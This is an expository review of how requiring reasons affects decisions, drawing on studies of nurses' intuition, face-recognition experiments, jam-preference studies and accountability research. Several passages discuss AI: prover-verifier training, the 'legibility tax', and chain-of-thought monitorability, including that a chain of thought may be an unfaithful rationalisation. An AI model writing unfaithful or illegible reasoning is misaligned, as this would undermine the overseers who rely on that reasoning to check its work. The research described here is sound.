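# Performance costs of requiring legible reasons from human and AI decision-makers

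## What a demand for legible reasons is, and how its cost is measured

Courts publish written opinions, hospital staff record the grounds for their decisions, and developers train some AI systems to show their working. In each case a decision-maker has to give legible reasons, which are reasons stated so that another person or system can follow them and spot errors. A reason requirement is any rule, instruction or training signal that makes a decision-maker give such reasons. Reasons make decisions easier to trust and to correct. Having to give them can also make the decisions better or worse.

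Ward nurses can make good decisions that they struggle to explain. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before any measurement shows it. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four hospital units to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, on a form that did not ask for reasons. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations, and a panel of three reviewers, blind to the scores, confirmed 380 (77%). The ordinary risk of transfer to intensive care was 0.15% per patient per day; with a score of 3 or 4 it was 2.6%. Nurses with more than a year's experience were right more often than newer ones (79% against 68%).

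Yet nurses have trouble saying what they are reacting to. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies of this kind of worry and collected phrases such as "gut feeling", "sixth sense" and "cannot put a finger on it".

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses successfully but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave cycling, recognising a face and diagnosing a disease as examples of things we "know but cannot tell". He also cited an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. How much of a skill is tacit can change. Polanyi accepted that motion studies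 can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and Douw and colleagues reduced the nurses' accounts to 37 signs, such as noisy breathing, clammy skin and restlessness. They sorted these signs into ten groups, one of which was still "knowing without a rationale".

The performance cost of a reason requirement is how much worse decisions are with the requirement than without it, given the same decision-maker and resources. If someone decides correctly 90% of the time when they don't have to explain and 86% of the time when they do, the cost is four percentage points. The cost is negative if the requirement improves decisions. The nurses' record can't be used to measure this cost, because nobody asked the nurses to justify their scores. Romero-Brufau and colleagues also could not tell how much the scores came from intuition and how much from conscious analysis.

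Much of the newer evidence concerns language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece after learning from a very large body of writing which pieces tend to follow which. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Developers often improve these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a scoring rule rewards some attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. A rule that rewards only correct answers does not favour working that a person could follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model on grade-school mathematics by rewarding only correct answers. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible but still ended in the right answer.

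### Three kinds of requirement

People use "giving reasons" for at least three different demands, and there is no cause to expect the same cost from each.

One such demand is to explain while deciding, giving reasons before the decision or along with it. A hospital would impose this if it made nurses write down their reasons before entering a worry score. The demand may change how people decide. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* reports that in over 80% of cases, fire commanders recognised the situation as a typical one and went straight to the usual action for it. There was evidence that they had compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases. A commander who had to set out the options and argue for one would be working in a way they were not used to.

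A stricter demand is that people decide only on what they can explain. This rules out acting on a hunch without stated grounds, however good the hunch is. Many hospitals have emergency teams that ward staff can call when a patient's vital signs pass set limits. Douw and colleagues note that where worry is not itself a ground for calling, nurses can find it harder to get help without objective evidence. Other hospitals let nurses call on worry alone, which in effect exempts them from the demand. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites a review at one hospital in which worry or concern prompted nearly 25% of the calls.

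A demand for reasons may affect a decision even when the explanation comes afterwards, as when the nurse calls the team and writes the note later. People who know they will have to justify a decision may avoid options that would be awkward to justify, and the demand then works much like a ban on whatever they cannot explain. The separation between deciding and explaining is more secure in AI systems built for it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes one such arrangement: one model learns only to solve problems correctly, and another then rewrites its solutions in a form that a less capable system can check, keeping the answer.

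An explanation written after a decision may also misdescribe what produced it. AI researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model needs the written reasoning to solve a sufficiently hard problem, while on an easy one the text may be a rationalisation unrelated to the computation. So a chain of thought can be an explanation during the decision or after it, and the wording alone may not reveal which.

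Research on accountability also distinguishes process accountability, which means having to justify how one made a decision, from outcome accountability, which means answering for how the decision turned out. Only process accountability requires reasons. For example, a fund manager who answers only for returns does not have to explain how she chose her investments.

### Two senses of "legible"

In political science, "legible" usually has a different meaning, which comes from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). The book describes how states tried to make societies legible by arranging the population in ways that simplified taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion. Administrative legibility is the arrangement of people, land and work so that a central office can record and manage them, for example through permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers. Scott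 worried that such schemes can override *metis*, the Greek word he used for practical knowledge gained from local experience.

*The Trouble with the View from Above* (Scott, Cato Unbound, 2010) describes a road between two towns in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, because it leads to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. The local names work for residents but are useless to an ambulance dispatcher, so the road is Route 77 on state maps.

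In AI research, "legible" describes a piece of reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues call an output legible if a person or another trusted system can understand it well enough to spot any error, and they compare such an output to a court's written opinion. They make the idea precise with a prover, the model that writes solutions, and a verifier, a usually weaker model that judges whether the solutions are correct. The verifier should accept the correct solutions of a helpful prover and reject every wrong solution from a prover trying to fool it. The test does not check how the prover actually reached its answer.

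Other AI researchers use "legible" more narrowly. Emmons and colleagues give a chain of thought full marks for legibility if a human can follow it, even if the reasoning is confused or mistaken. They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. A reader looking for errors needs both legibility and coverage. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that developers' models are hard to compare because there are no standard measurement methods. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported greater difficulty in monitoring the reasoning of their newest models.

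Administrative legibility changes the thing being managed and doesn't require anyone to give reasons, whereas legibility in the AI sense changes an argument so that readers can find mistakes in it. Both are meant to help an outsider. The name Route 77 helps a dispatcher who may never have seen Durham, and a checkable solution helps someone who might not have been able to produce it. Both also depend on who is reading. The old road names were perfectly clear to locals, and Emmons and colleagues give a lower score to a chain of thought that is not in the user's own language. Anything the outsider cannot understand has to be changed or left out, and any loss of performance is likely to start there.

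### How a requirement can lower or raise performance

Putting a skill into words may interfere with the skill. Polanyi argued that attending to the parts of a performance impairs their "smooth integration" into the whole, so that a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball, for example, misses the stroke. He argued from examples, but psychologists have since tested a version of his claim. They found that describing something in words can make people worse at recognising it later, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Polanyi did not think the damage had to last. He thought taking a skill apart could deepen a person's understanding of it, as long as they then put the parts back together.

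A separate loss occurs when people keep the skill but whatever they cannot put into words is left out of the decision. The review by Douw and colleagues may show a trace of this. Nurses in the interviews and other qualitative studies described knowing without a rationale, but that category is missing from the five studies that analysed emergency calls made out of worry. Those calls may have had firmer grounds, or the records may have had no place for a feeling.

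*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much nurses' unstated concern can improve predictions. The researchers used intensive-care records from 208 US hospitals to try to predict deaths and cardiac arrests 12 hours ahead. They graded the predictions by F-measure, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of emergencies caught and has a maximum of 1. A standard score based on vital signs and level of consciousness reached 0.16. A model that also used how often nurses recorded observations, which they tend to do more when they are concerned, reached 0.25. Some of that gain may not come from the nurses, because the researchers fitted the combined model to the data but used a fixed cut-off for the standard score.

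The decision-maker may also pick an option that is easy to defend over the one that seems best. People sometimes do this to avoid an argument, even when they know which option is better and can say why. Byrne and colleagues report that nurses value warning scores partly because a score lends credibility to their concerns when they speak to colleagues from other professions. A nurse who expects a challenge therefore has some motive to wait for the score.

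Explaining also takes time and money. Clinicians who type out their reasons have less time for patients, and a long chain of thought takes computation. This loss occurs even when giving reasons doesn't affect the quality of the thinking, and extra staff or computing power can make up for it.

However, requiring legible reasons can also improve decisions by making decision-makers think when they would otherwise have thought little. Language models are the clearest example, since prompting them to write out a chain of thought often makes their answers more accurate. A requirement can also deter carelessness and self-dealing. An official who must publish the grounds for awarding a contract will find it harder to give it to a relative. Legible reasons also let other people catch errors. When Kirchner and colleagues gave human checkers 45 seconds per solution, the checkers could reliably tell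 right from wrong in the original model's solutions, but they became slower and less accurate after training for correctness alone had made the solutions strange.

Unexplained judgement is not always worth protecting. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of children with fever, clinicians' feeling that a child was seriously ill did little to predict serious bacterial infection, especially when the clinician was a trainee. Their feeling that a child was fine was more informative. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors influencing the timing of admission to hospital* describes another study, in which acting on gut feeling could have caught two of six missed cases of serious illness, but with 44 false alarms. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A rule that filtered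 out such feelings would do less harm here than on the wards where experienced nurses kept their worry scores.

Requiring reasons can make the decision-maker less accurate and still improve the final result, because some of the benefit comes from other people. Suppose again that accuracy falls from 90% to 86% when someone has to explain. If a reviewer who reads the reasons corrects half of the errors and overturns no correct decisions, the final accuracy is 93%, which is higher than the 90% achieved without the requirement.

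### What a fair measurement needs

A fair measurement compares the same decision-maker with and without the requirement, or compares two randomly assigned groups, only one of which has the requirement. Both sides have equal resources and are scored against a known right answer.

Studies of existing practice usually lack a fair comparison. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, a retrospective study at a single institution, is typical. It states that selection bias may limit its conclusions about cause and effect. Patients who worry a nurse differ from other patients to begin with. Random assignment removes that difference, but the groups may still differ in other ways. Wan and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a warning system that infers nurses' concern from the pattern of their record-keeping, so nobody has to put the concern into words.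 Patients in hospital units with the system had a 35.6% lower risk of death than patients in units with usual care. The units with the system also got a new dashboard and training, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from sparing nurses an explanation.

Equal resources can mean two things. If both groups have ten minutes in total, the group that must explain has less time to decide, and the result includes the effect of that lost time. If both have ten minutes to decide and the explaining group gets extra time to explain, the result shows only how having to explain affects the thinking. Both are reasonable to measure, but the results are not interchangeable.

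The right answer must be determined independently of the reasons. Judges who read a well-argued justification may think better of the decision behind it, and the group that had to explain would then score higher because of its writing. The reviewers in the study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues avoided a related problem by working without seeing the nurses' scores.

Kirchner and colleagues come close to meeting all these conditions. Starting from the same model each time and using problems with known answers, they trained one version for correctness alone and another for both correctness and acceptance by a verifier. The version trained with the verifier was as easy for humans to check as the original model and considerably more accurate, but it was less accurate than the version trained for correctness alone. This difference in accuracy between the two trained versions is the legibility tax.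 Comparing the checkable version only with the original would have shown a gain, so a claim about cost means little without knowing the comparison. Scoring was also easy because each grade-school mathematics problem has one right answer. A nurse's decision to call the emergency team is harder to score, because a timely call may prevent the event that would have proved it right.

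## Laboratory experiments on describing faces, tastes and movements

Face recognition is the best-tested case of words interfering with a skill. Psychologists have run one experiment, which uses a short film of a bank robbery, with thousands of volunteers. Its results bear on Polanyi's claim that attending to the parts of a performance can spoil the whole. Researchers have also tested for the effect in wine tasting, puzzle solving and golf, but with much less data.

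### The robbery video

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed participants a 44-second video of a staged robbery and then gave them an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Half of the participants then spent five minutes writing as detailed a description of the robber as they could, while the others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then saw a line-up of eight photographs that included the robber, and either picked someone or said he was not there. Those who had described the robber picked him about 25 percentage points less often. In another experiment, where participants wrote the description straight after the video and saw the line-up ten minutes later, the deficit was 22 points.

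This comes close to a fair measurement because there was a right answer and both groups spent the same time writing, so lost time alone doesn't explain the deficit. But the samples were small. In the experiment with the immediate description, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) ran from a deficit of 44 points to less than 1. The researchers also assigned people to conditions in small groups instead of one by one, so anything odd about a session affected everyone in it.

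Later studies mostly found smaller effects. *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) pooled 29 comparisons covering 2,018 people and found a small negative correlation of about −0.12 between describing a face and identifying it, equivalent to a deficit of about 12 percentage points. Some of the studies found no effect, and a few found that describing helped. Even the average may overstate the effect. Another researcher later calculated that the published experiments had produced more statistically significant results than would be expected from such small samples, which suggests that some nonsignificant results were not published.

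### The 2014 replication

In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories to settle the size of the effect. Each laboratory registered its plans before collecting data. Jonathan Schooler supplied the original video and photographs and checked the protocol. Participants who did not describe the robber listed countries and capitals instead of US states, which people outside the United States might not know. The analysis covered only participants aged 18 to 25 who were white, because the robber was white and earlier work suggested a weaker effect for faces of another race.

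The organisers intended to copy the experiment with the 20-minute wait before the description, but the protocol mistakenly put the description straight after the video, followed by a 20-minute crossword task. Researchers at one of the laboratories noticed the error before anyone had analysed the results, and 22 of the teams then ran the experiment again in the intended order. The mistake was useful because the two orders gave very different results.

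| Experiment | Wait before describing | Wait between describing and line-up | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, immediate description | none | 10 minutes | 22 points |
| Replication, 31 laboratories | none | 20 minutes | 4 points |
| Original, delayed description | 20 minutes | none | 25 points |
| Replication, 22 laboratories | 20 minutes | none | 16 points |

The confidence interval for the deficit was 0.9 to 7.2 points when people described the robber immediately and 12.1 to 20.5 points when they described the robber after a delay. When the description was delayed, all 22 laboratories found a deficit of more than 10 points. When it was immediate, no laboratory could rule out an effect of zero from its own data, and in some laboratories the people who described the robber did better. The psychologist Rolf Zwaan, whose laboratory took part, had expected the experiment to fail and found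 no clear effect in his own data. The 4-point deficit was visible only after the organisers pooled the results from all the laboratories.

Changing the order changed both how long people waited before describing the robber and how long they then waited before the line-up. Alogna and colleagues explain why police would want to know which delay causes the harm. Witnesses rarely see a line-up minutes after giving a description, so if the harm depends on that short gap, it will seldom arise in real cases. But witnesses also rarely describe a criminal right after the crime, so if the harm comes from waiting before the description, it could affect most of them.

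Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear effect amplification*, varied the wait before the description in an online experiment with 4,501 American adults. Describing the robber made almost no difference after 5 or 10 minutes, but it lowered correct identifications by about 7 points after 15 minutes and 6 points after 20. Everyone saw the line-up about 25 minutes after the video, so a longer wait before the description still meant a shorter one after it. A follow-up with 3,174 people gives some evidence about which wait matters more. Describing the robber after 14 minutes and going straight to the line-up lowered correct identifications by 8 points, about the same as describing him after 15 minutes and then waiting five minutes in the main experiment. This suggests that the wait before the description matters more than the wait after it, at least over such short gaps.

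Protzko and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the effect rises abruptly somewhere between 12 and 14 minutes. Participants who described the robber picked him 27% of the time, whether they described him after 10 minutes or after 14. The deficit was larger at 14 minutes because the comparison group did better (35%, against 28% at 10 minutes), and the 10-minute and 14-minute groups were recruited separately. The broader contrast between short and long waits is better supported, since it agrees with the laboratory results. The effect can also disappear easily. In the same project's pilot tests, it appeared among people using desktop computers but not among those using phones or tablets.

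The same team found that describing the robber for one minute did as much harm as describing him for five. People who solved sudoku puzzles for the whole interval did as well as people who listed capitals, so the deficit seems to come from the description rather than from a benefit of listing capitals.

### What describing does to a witness

Psychologists have three main explanations for the deficit. The original one is that people describe the face badly, then rely partly on that description, rather than on their visual memory alone, when they see the line-up. Several results fit this explanation. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews experiments in which the effect was strongest when researchers made people fill 25 lines with description, even if they felt they were guessing. In another experiment, people who gave a long, detailed interview got more details wrong, and those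 who got more wrong did worse at the line-up.

But many studies have found no link between how well people described a face and how well they recognised it, as there should be if bad descriptions did the damage. Describing one face has also made people worse at recognising a different face, and in one experiment describing a car impaired memory for a face. The image also seems to remain in memory. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997), in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, point to another of the 1990 experiments, in which giving people less time to respond reduced the impairment. The idea was that people consult the image before the words, so a quick answer relies more on the image.

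Another explanation is that describing something changes how people look at faces afterwards. We recognise a face mostly as a whole but describe it feature by feature, and the habit of attending to separate features may carry over to the line-up. This would explain why describing a car can affect memory for a face. Researchers have produced a similar deficit without any description, by showing people the robbery video and then large letters made up of small ones, such as an S made of Js. People who named the small letters were worse at identifying the robber than a comparison group, and people who named the large letters were better. Listening to music or working on a maze after the description removed the deficit, which is consistent with a temporary habit of attention. However, Chin and Schooler note that surprisingly few researchers had tried to measure the supposed shift in attention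 directly.

Finally, describing a face may make witnesses more reluctant to choose anyone, perhaps because struggling to describe it makes them doubt their memory. Clare and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Verbalizing facial memory*, found that describers chose someone less often, whether or not the criminal was in the line-up. When they removed the option of answering "not present", describing had no effect. In other experiments, describers did worse even without that option, so reluctance to choose can't explain every result.

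Caution does explain a good deal of the replication results. In both orders, describers' mistakes were less often wrong identifications and more often answers of "not present". The figures from Protzko and colleagues for a 20-minute wait and a five-minute description show the same pattern more fully:

| Answer | Listed capitals | Described the robber |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the robber | 29.8% | 23.9% |
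| Picked someone else | 47.0% | 37.4% |
| "Not present" | 23.2% | 38.7% |

The describers identified the robber less often than the other group, but they also accused fewer innocent people. Among those who picked someone, 39% were right in both groups. When there was a 15-minute wait, 32% of the describers who picked someone were right, against 39% of the others, so caution alone doesn't explain why the describers did worse after the wait.

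Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018), in *The effects of verbal descriptions on performance in lineups and showups*, point out that a line-up that always contains the robber cannot properly separate poor memory from caution, because a witness who refuses to choose looks the same as one who has forgotten. They therefore gave half of their participants a line-up without the robber, which let them measure how well people told the guilty from the innocent, regardless of how willing they were to choose. Describing the robber reduced this ability when participants did it after 20 minutes, but not when they did it straight away. The late descriptions contained fewer details that set the robber apart and more that fitted everyone in the line-up. This supports a version of the original explanation, in which the words do harm when they are too general to be useful.

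Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, then used the same procedure with 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 and 1,000 people aged 60 or over. In both age groups, describing the criminal reduced correct identifications but did not make people worse at telling the guilty from the innocent, which is consistent with their being more cautious about picking anyone from the lineup. Two careful studies using the delayed description therefore disagree on whether describing a face harms memory for it at all.

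If describing a face makes witnesses worse at recognising it, they will be less accurate in any line-up. If it only makes them more cautious, they will make fewer correct identifications when the police have the right suspect, but also fewer false ones when the police don't. A court that cares more about avoiding the conviction of innocent people might welcome that caution.

Describing a face can even help people recognise it later. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people saw a series of faces. They later recognised a face better if they had described it as soon as it disappeared than if they had counted backwards instead. This was true even when they did not know beforehand which faces they would have to describe. In one experiment, the test included composites with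 the eyes and mouth of one face and the nose and outline of another. People were better at telling the composites from the real faces if they had described the originals. Describing a face immediately may give people extra details to remember, but this will help only if the test calls for those details.

*Dissociating Positive and Negative Influences of Verbal Processing on the Recognition* (2012) reports that describing pictures after seeing them interfered with recognising unfamiliar faces and objects but not familiar ones.

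### Wine, puzzles and golf

If words do harm when they fit a perception badly, they should do the most harm to people who perceive more than they can say. Melcher and Schooler tested this with wine in a 1996 study that Chin and Schooler describe. The participants were people who did not drink wine, wine drinkers with no training, and experts, who were professionals or had taken wine seminars. They tasted a wine, then either described it or did an unrelated task, and then tried to pick it out from other wines. Describing the wine impaired recognition only among the untrained drinkers. Presumably, they could taste differences they had no words for, while the experts had the words and the non-drinkers noticed little.

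The three groups may have differed in other ways, because people had chosen whether to drink wine or study it. In 2004 the same two researchers therefore trained people to recognise mushrooms, a subject new to them. Some participants practised telling the mushrooms apart by eye, and others learned concepts for classifying them. Describing a mushroom made the people trained by eye worse at recognising it later, but tended to help those who had learned the concepts. In a study of faces with related results, describing a face impaired recognition most among people who were good at recognising faces but had lower school or college grades, which the researchers used as a rough measure of verbal ability. These results also fit the explanation based on attention. People trained by eye may have learned to see a mushroom as a whole, and describing it may then have drawn their attention to its parts.

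Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) studied problem solving instead of recognition. They asked people to think aloud while working on insight problems, which people tend to solve through a sudden change in how they see the question, and analytic problems, which can be solved by step-by-step reasoning. Thinking aloud made people worse at the insight problems but not at the analytic ones. So requiring people to think aloud could hurt their performance on puzzles that call for a fresh idea without affecting their calculations. The effect may also depend on who is talking. In a 2002 study by Heejung Kim, thinking aloud impaired the performance of East Asian Americans on reasoning problems but not that of European Americans.

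Flegal and Anderson (2008) tested whether describing a movement impairs it. Golfers of low and intermediate skill learned a putting task, then either described their putting in detail or did an unrelated verbal task, and then putted again. The better golfers did worse after describing their putting, while the weaker ones were unaffected. This resembles Polanyi's batsman, except that the golfers attended to the parts of the stroke before playing it, not during it. It is less clear whether beginners in general are unaffected. Protzko and colleagues list, among later extensions of verbal overshadowing, a 2013 paper by Chauvel and colleagues titled *Novice motor performance: better not to verbalize*.

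None of these studies has been replicated on the scale of the robbery video experiment. The mushroom experiment supports the wine result, but it came from the same researchers. Schooler (2014) writes in *Turning the Lens* that the effects in his work on insight problems, analogies, music and maps were easier to obtain at first than later. The usual explanation is that small early studies get published when chance has inflated their results. The wine, insight and golf findings are therefore better treated as plausible but not established, and their original effect sizes are probably too high.

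### Describing a perception and justifying a decision

Before they had any decision to make, witnesses in the robbery experiments described what they had seen. Nobody asked them why they then picked a particular photograph, whereas a reason requirement makes people give the grounds for a choice. Someone can describe a face at length without knowing why one photograph looked right. The experiments on insight problems are closer to a reason requirement, because participants put their own thinking into words. Psychologists have also asked people to give reasons for their preferences, for example among strawberry jams, and computer scientists have tried a version of the face task on AI models.

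The face experiments are most relevant where a rule makes people record what they perceive before they judge it. If a hospital required nurses to describe a patient's appearance before giving a worry score, the results with the robbery video suggest that the description would do less harm if written at the bedside than from memory later in the shift. This is only an analogy, because a nurse, unlike a witness, can look again at the person being described.

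A good vocabulary might also reduce the harm. Wine seminars appear to give drinkers words for more of what they notice, and the 37 signs of deterioration that Douw and colleagues collected could do the same for nurses. Some information will still be lost when one person describes something to another. In *Let's talk about faces*, each member of a pair saw one photograph, and the two had to work out by talking whether both photographs showed the same person. Their accuracy was 72%, about 10% lower than that of individuals who could see both photographs. The pairs were also too ready to decide that the faces matched, perhaps because each person tended to agree with whatever feature the other had just described.

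## Laboratory experiments on explaining choices and answering for them

Some psychologists have asked people to explain their choices and compared those choices with ones made without explanation. In other experiments, people made decisions knowing that someone would question them about those decisions. At work, explaining a choice and answering for it usually go together, because an employee who writes a justification expects somebody to read it. Researchers can separate the two in the laboratory, and their effects differ.

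### Jam, courses and posters

In the most famous of these experiments, Wilson and Schooler (1991, *Thinking too much*) had 49 college students taste five brands of strawberry jam, ranging from trained experts' favourite to one the experts had ranked in the mid-forties. Some of the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Everyone then rated the jams. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel explain in a teaching video that the experimenter threw the written reasons away. A second experimenter, who did not know which students had given reasons, then collected the ratings anonymously.

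*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, reports how closely the students' preferences correlated with the experts' ranking. The correlation was 0.55 for students who had not explained their preferences and 0.11 for those who had, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

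Wilson and Schooler argue that people don't know exactly why they like one jam more than another, so when they look for reasons, they find features that are easy to name, such as tartness or chunkiness. They then rate the jam by those features, even if the features had little to do with how much they enjoyed it. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons. They could also have matched because the students wanted to appear consistent, but the students had little cause to, since they did not have to hand the reasons in.

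Newell and Shanks think the experiment is better known than it deserves to be. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they were explaining remembered tastes. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but the harm was also smaller in the robbery experiments when people wrote straight away.

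In Wilson and Schooler's other experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed why they felt as they did about each course, and others rated how much each piece of information influenced them. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion (measured by students' evaluations of the courses) than a comparison group's did. In *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009) point out that rating everything did more harm than giving reasons. Wilson and Schooler suggest that the rating task made the courses look more alike, since every course has some good points and some bad ones. In *Thinking too much or too little?*, Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) repeated the course experiment with some changes and found that students who examined their thinking remembered less of the important information.

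Because disagreeing with an expert about jam is not clearly a mistake, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) used people's own later satisfaction as the test. The researchers showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous, and let each student take one home. Among students who had first written down why they liked or disliked each poster, 64% chose a painting, compared with 95% of the others. About three and a half weeks later, the researchers telephoned to ask whether the students had hung the poster, planned to keep it and still liked it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied.

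The researchers concluded that explaining had temporarily changed the students' taste. That may be only part of the explanation, because the students who gave reasons and still chose a painting, of whom there were only 14, were also somewhat less satisfied than students in the comparison group who chose one.

The effect also appears in judgments that aren't matters of taste. Thorsteinson and Withrow describe a 1999 experiment by Halberstadt and Levine on college basketball, where predictions can be checked against the final score. People who thought about their reasons were worse at predicting the winners than people who went by gut feeling.

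Thorsteinson and Withrow's own experiment found no harm from listing reasons. They showed 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments, one fact at a time. The best apartment had nine good features and three bad ones, and the worst had the reverse. Students who then spent four minutes listing reasons for and against each apartment rated them much as other students did, including those who rated them immediately. With fewer than 40 students per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Thorsteinson and Withrow also suggest that explaining was unlikely to change the students' judgments much because they had only read about the apartments, so everything they knew was already in words. Someone who visits an apartment also forms impressions that are hard to describe.

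Psychologists do not appear to have repeated the jam experiment on nearly as large a scale as the robbery video experiment. The jam experiment shows that giving reasons can change a preference, but the size of the change is uncertain.

### Thinking aloud, explaining and learning

Researchers who study problem solving often ask people to think aloud, so they need to know whether this changes the thinking. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that it depends on what people are asked to say. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 can say the intermediate results aloud, since they would have had them in mind anyway. If they must also explain why they started with the tens, they have to come up with something new, which may change what they do next.

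Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while working with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud alone made practically no difference to performance (correlation −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than the silent groups. Speaking of any kind tended to slow people down, so some of the benefit of explaining may have come from the extra time.

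An average close to zero can hide harm on particular tasks, such as the insight problems that Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks used. The tasks also differ from choosing a jam. In an early study, Gagné and Smith (1962) had teenage boys practise the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Boys who had to state a reason for every move later solved a harder version in fewer moves than boys who did not. A player can work out from the rules whether a move is good, and so can find a sound reason for making it.

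Explaining also helps people learn. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues gave schoolchildren a text about the circulation of the blood. Children who explained each line to themselves understood more afterwards than children who read the text twice. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 64 research reports on this technique and found an average gain of 0.55 standard deviations, which would lift an average student above roughly 70% of those who had not explained. Explaining seems to help by exposing gaps in learners' understanding and by making them look for general principles. The gain appears on later tests, so requiring reasons could improve a trainee's future decisions even if it didn't improve the current one.

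Looking for general principles hinders learning when the principles have exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, taught people to sort items into two categories, using vehicles in one experiment and descriptions of people in another. For some learners, a broad pattern correctly predicted the category of every item. For others, the pattern had exceptions, so they also had to learn about individual items to sort everything correctly. Among these learners, people who had to explain why each item belonged to its category learned more slowly than people who did not. They kept looking for a rule that covered everything, and so kept misplacing the exceptions.

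The learners failed to acquire a skill because the request for an explanation directed them to the part of the problem that a rule could cover, whereas in the jam experiment giving reasons disturbed a preference people already had. Experienced people often know many exceptions, and trainees who must justify every judgement by a rule might learn them more slowly. The experiments only raise that possibility, since they were short and used invented categories.

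### Answering to someone else

In research on accountability, people expect to justify themselves to somebody, unlike the students in the jam, poster and apartment experiments, who did not expect anyone to judge their reasons. Expecting to justify themselves gives people a motive both to think harder and to protect themselves.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability reduced some errors, made no difference to others and made some worse. It encouraged careful, self-critical thought mainly when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to answer to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know and who cared about accuracy and about how they reached their judgement. People who knew the audience's views tended to move towards them, which takes less effort than thinking the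 question through. Those who learned only after committing themselves that they would have to answer for their choice tended to look for ways to defend it.

In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades from useful information, such as how many hours a student worked each week. Adding irrelevant details about the student made the predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions, because they tried to take everything into account, including the irrelevant details. Rating every fact about a course may have done similar damage in Wilson and Schooler's experiment.

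Expecting to justify a choice can also make people favour options that are easy to defend. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied how consumers choose among products when they must trade one quality against another, such as price against performance. The same product tends to be more popular when it is the middle option in the range offered. This tendency was stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. A middle option is easy to defend as a compromise, whatever the buyer wants.

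Most of these experiments compare people who must answer to someone with people who don't have to. An employer is more likely to choose between process accountability (judging people on how they decided) and outcome accountability (judging them on how the decision turned out). *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) compared the two in three experiments. Participants learned to predict a quantity from several clues. In the simpler tasks, each clue added or subtracted a fixed amount, while in the more complex ones, the meaning of one clue depended on the others.

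Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability in the simple tasks, but not in the complex ones. The researchers' explanation is that having to justify a method improves analysis, in which people weight each clue and add up the results. This procedure cannot account for interactions between clues. People can handle those interactions by comparing a new case with cases they remember. Process accountability did not improve this use of memory, but it did not damage it either, which is some evidence against the idea that asking for reasons always spoils intuitive judgement.

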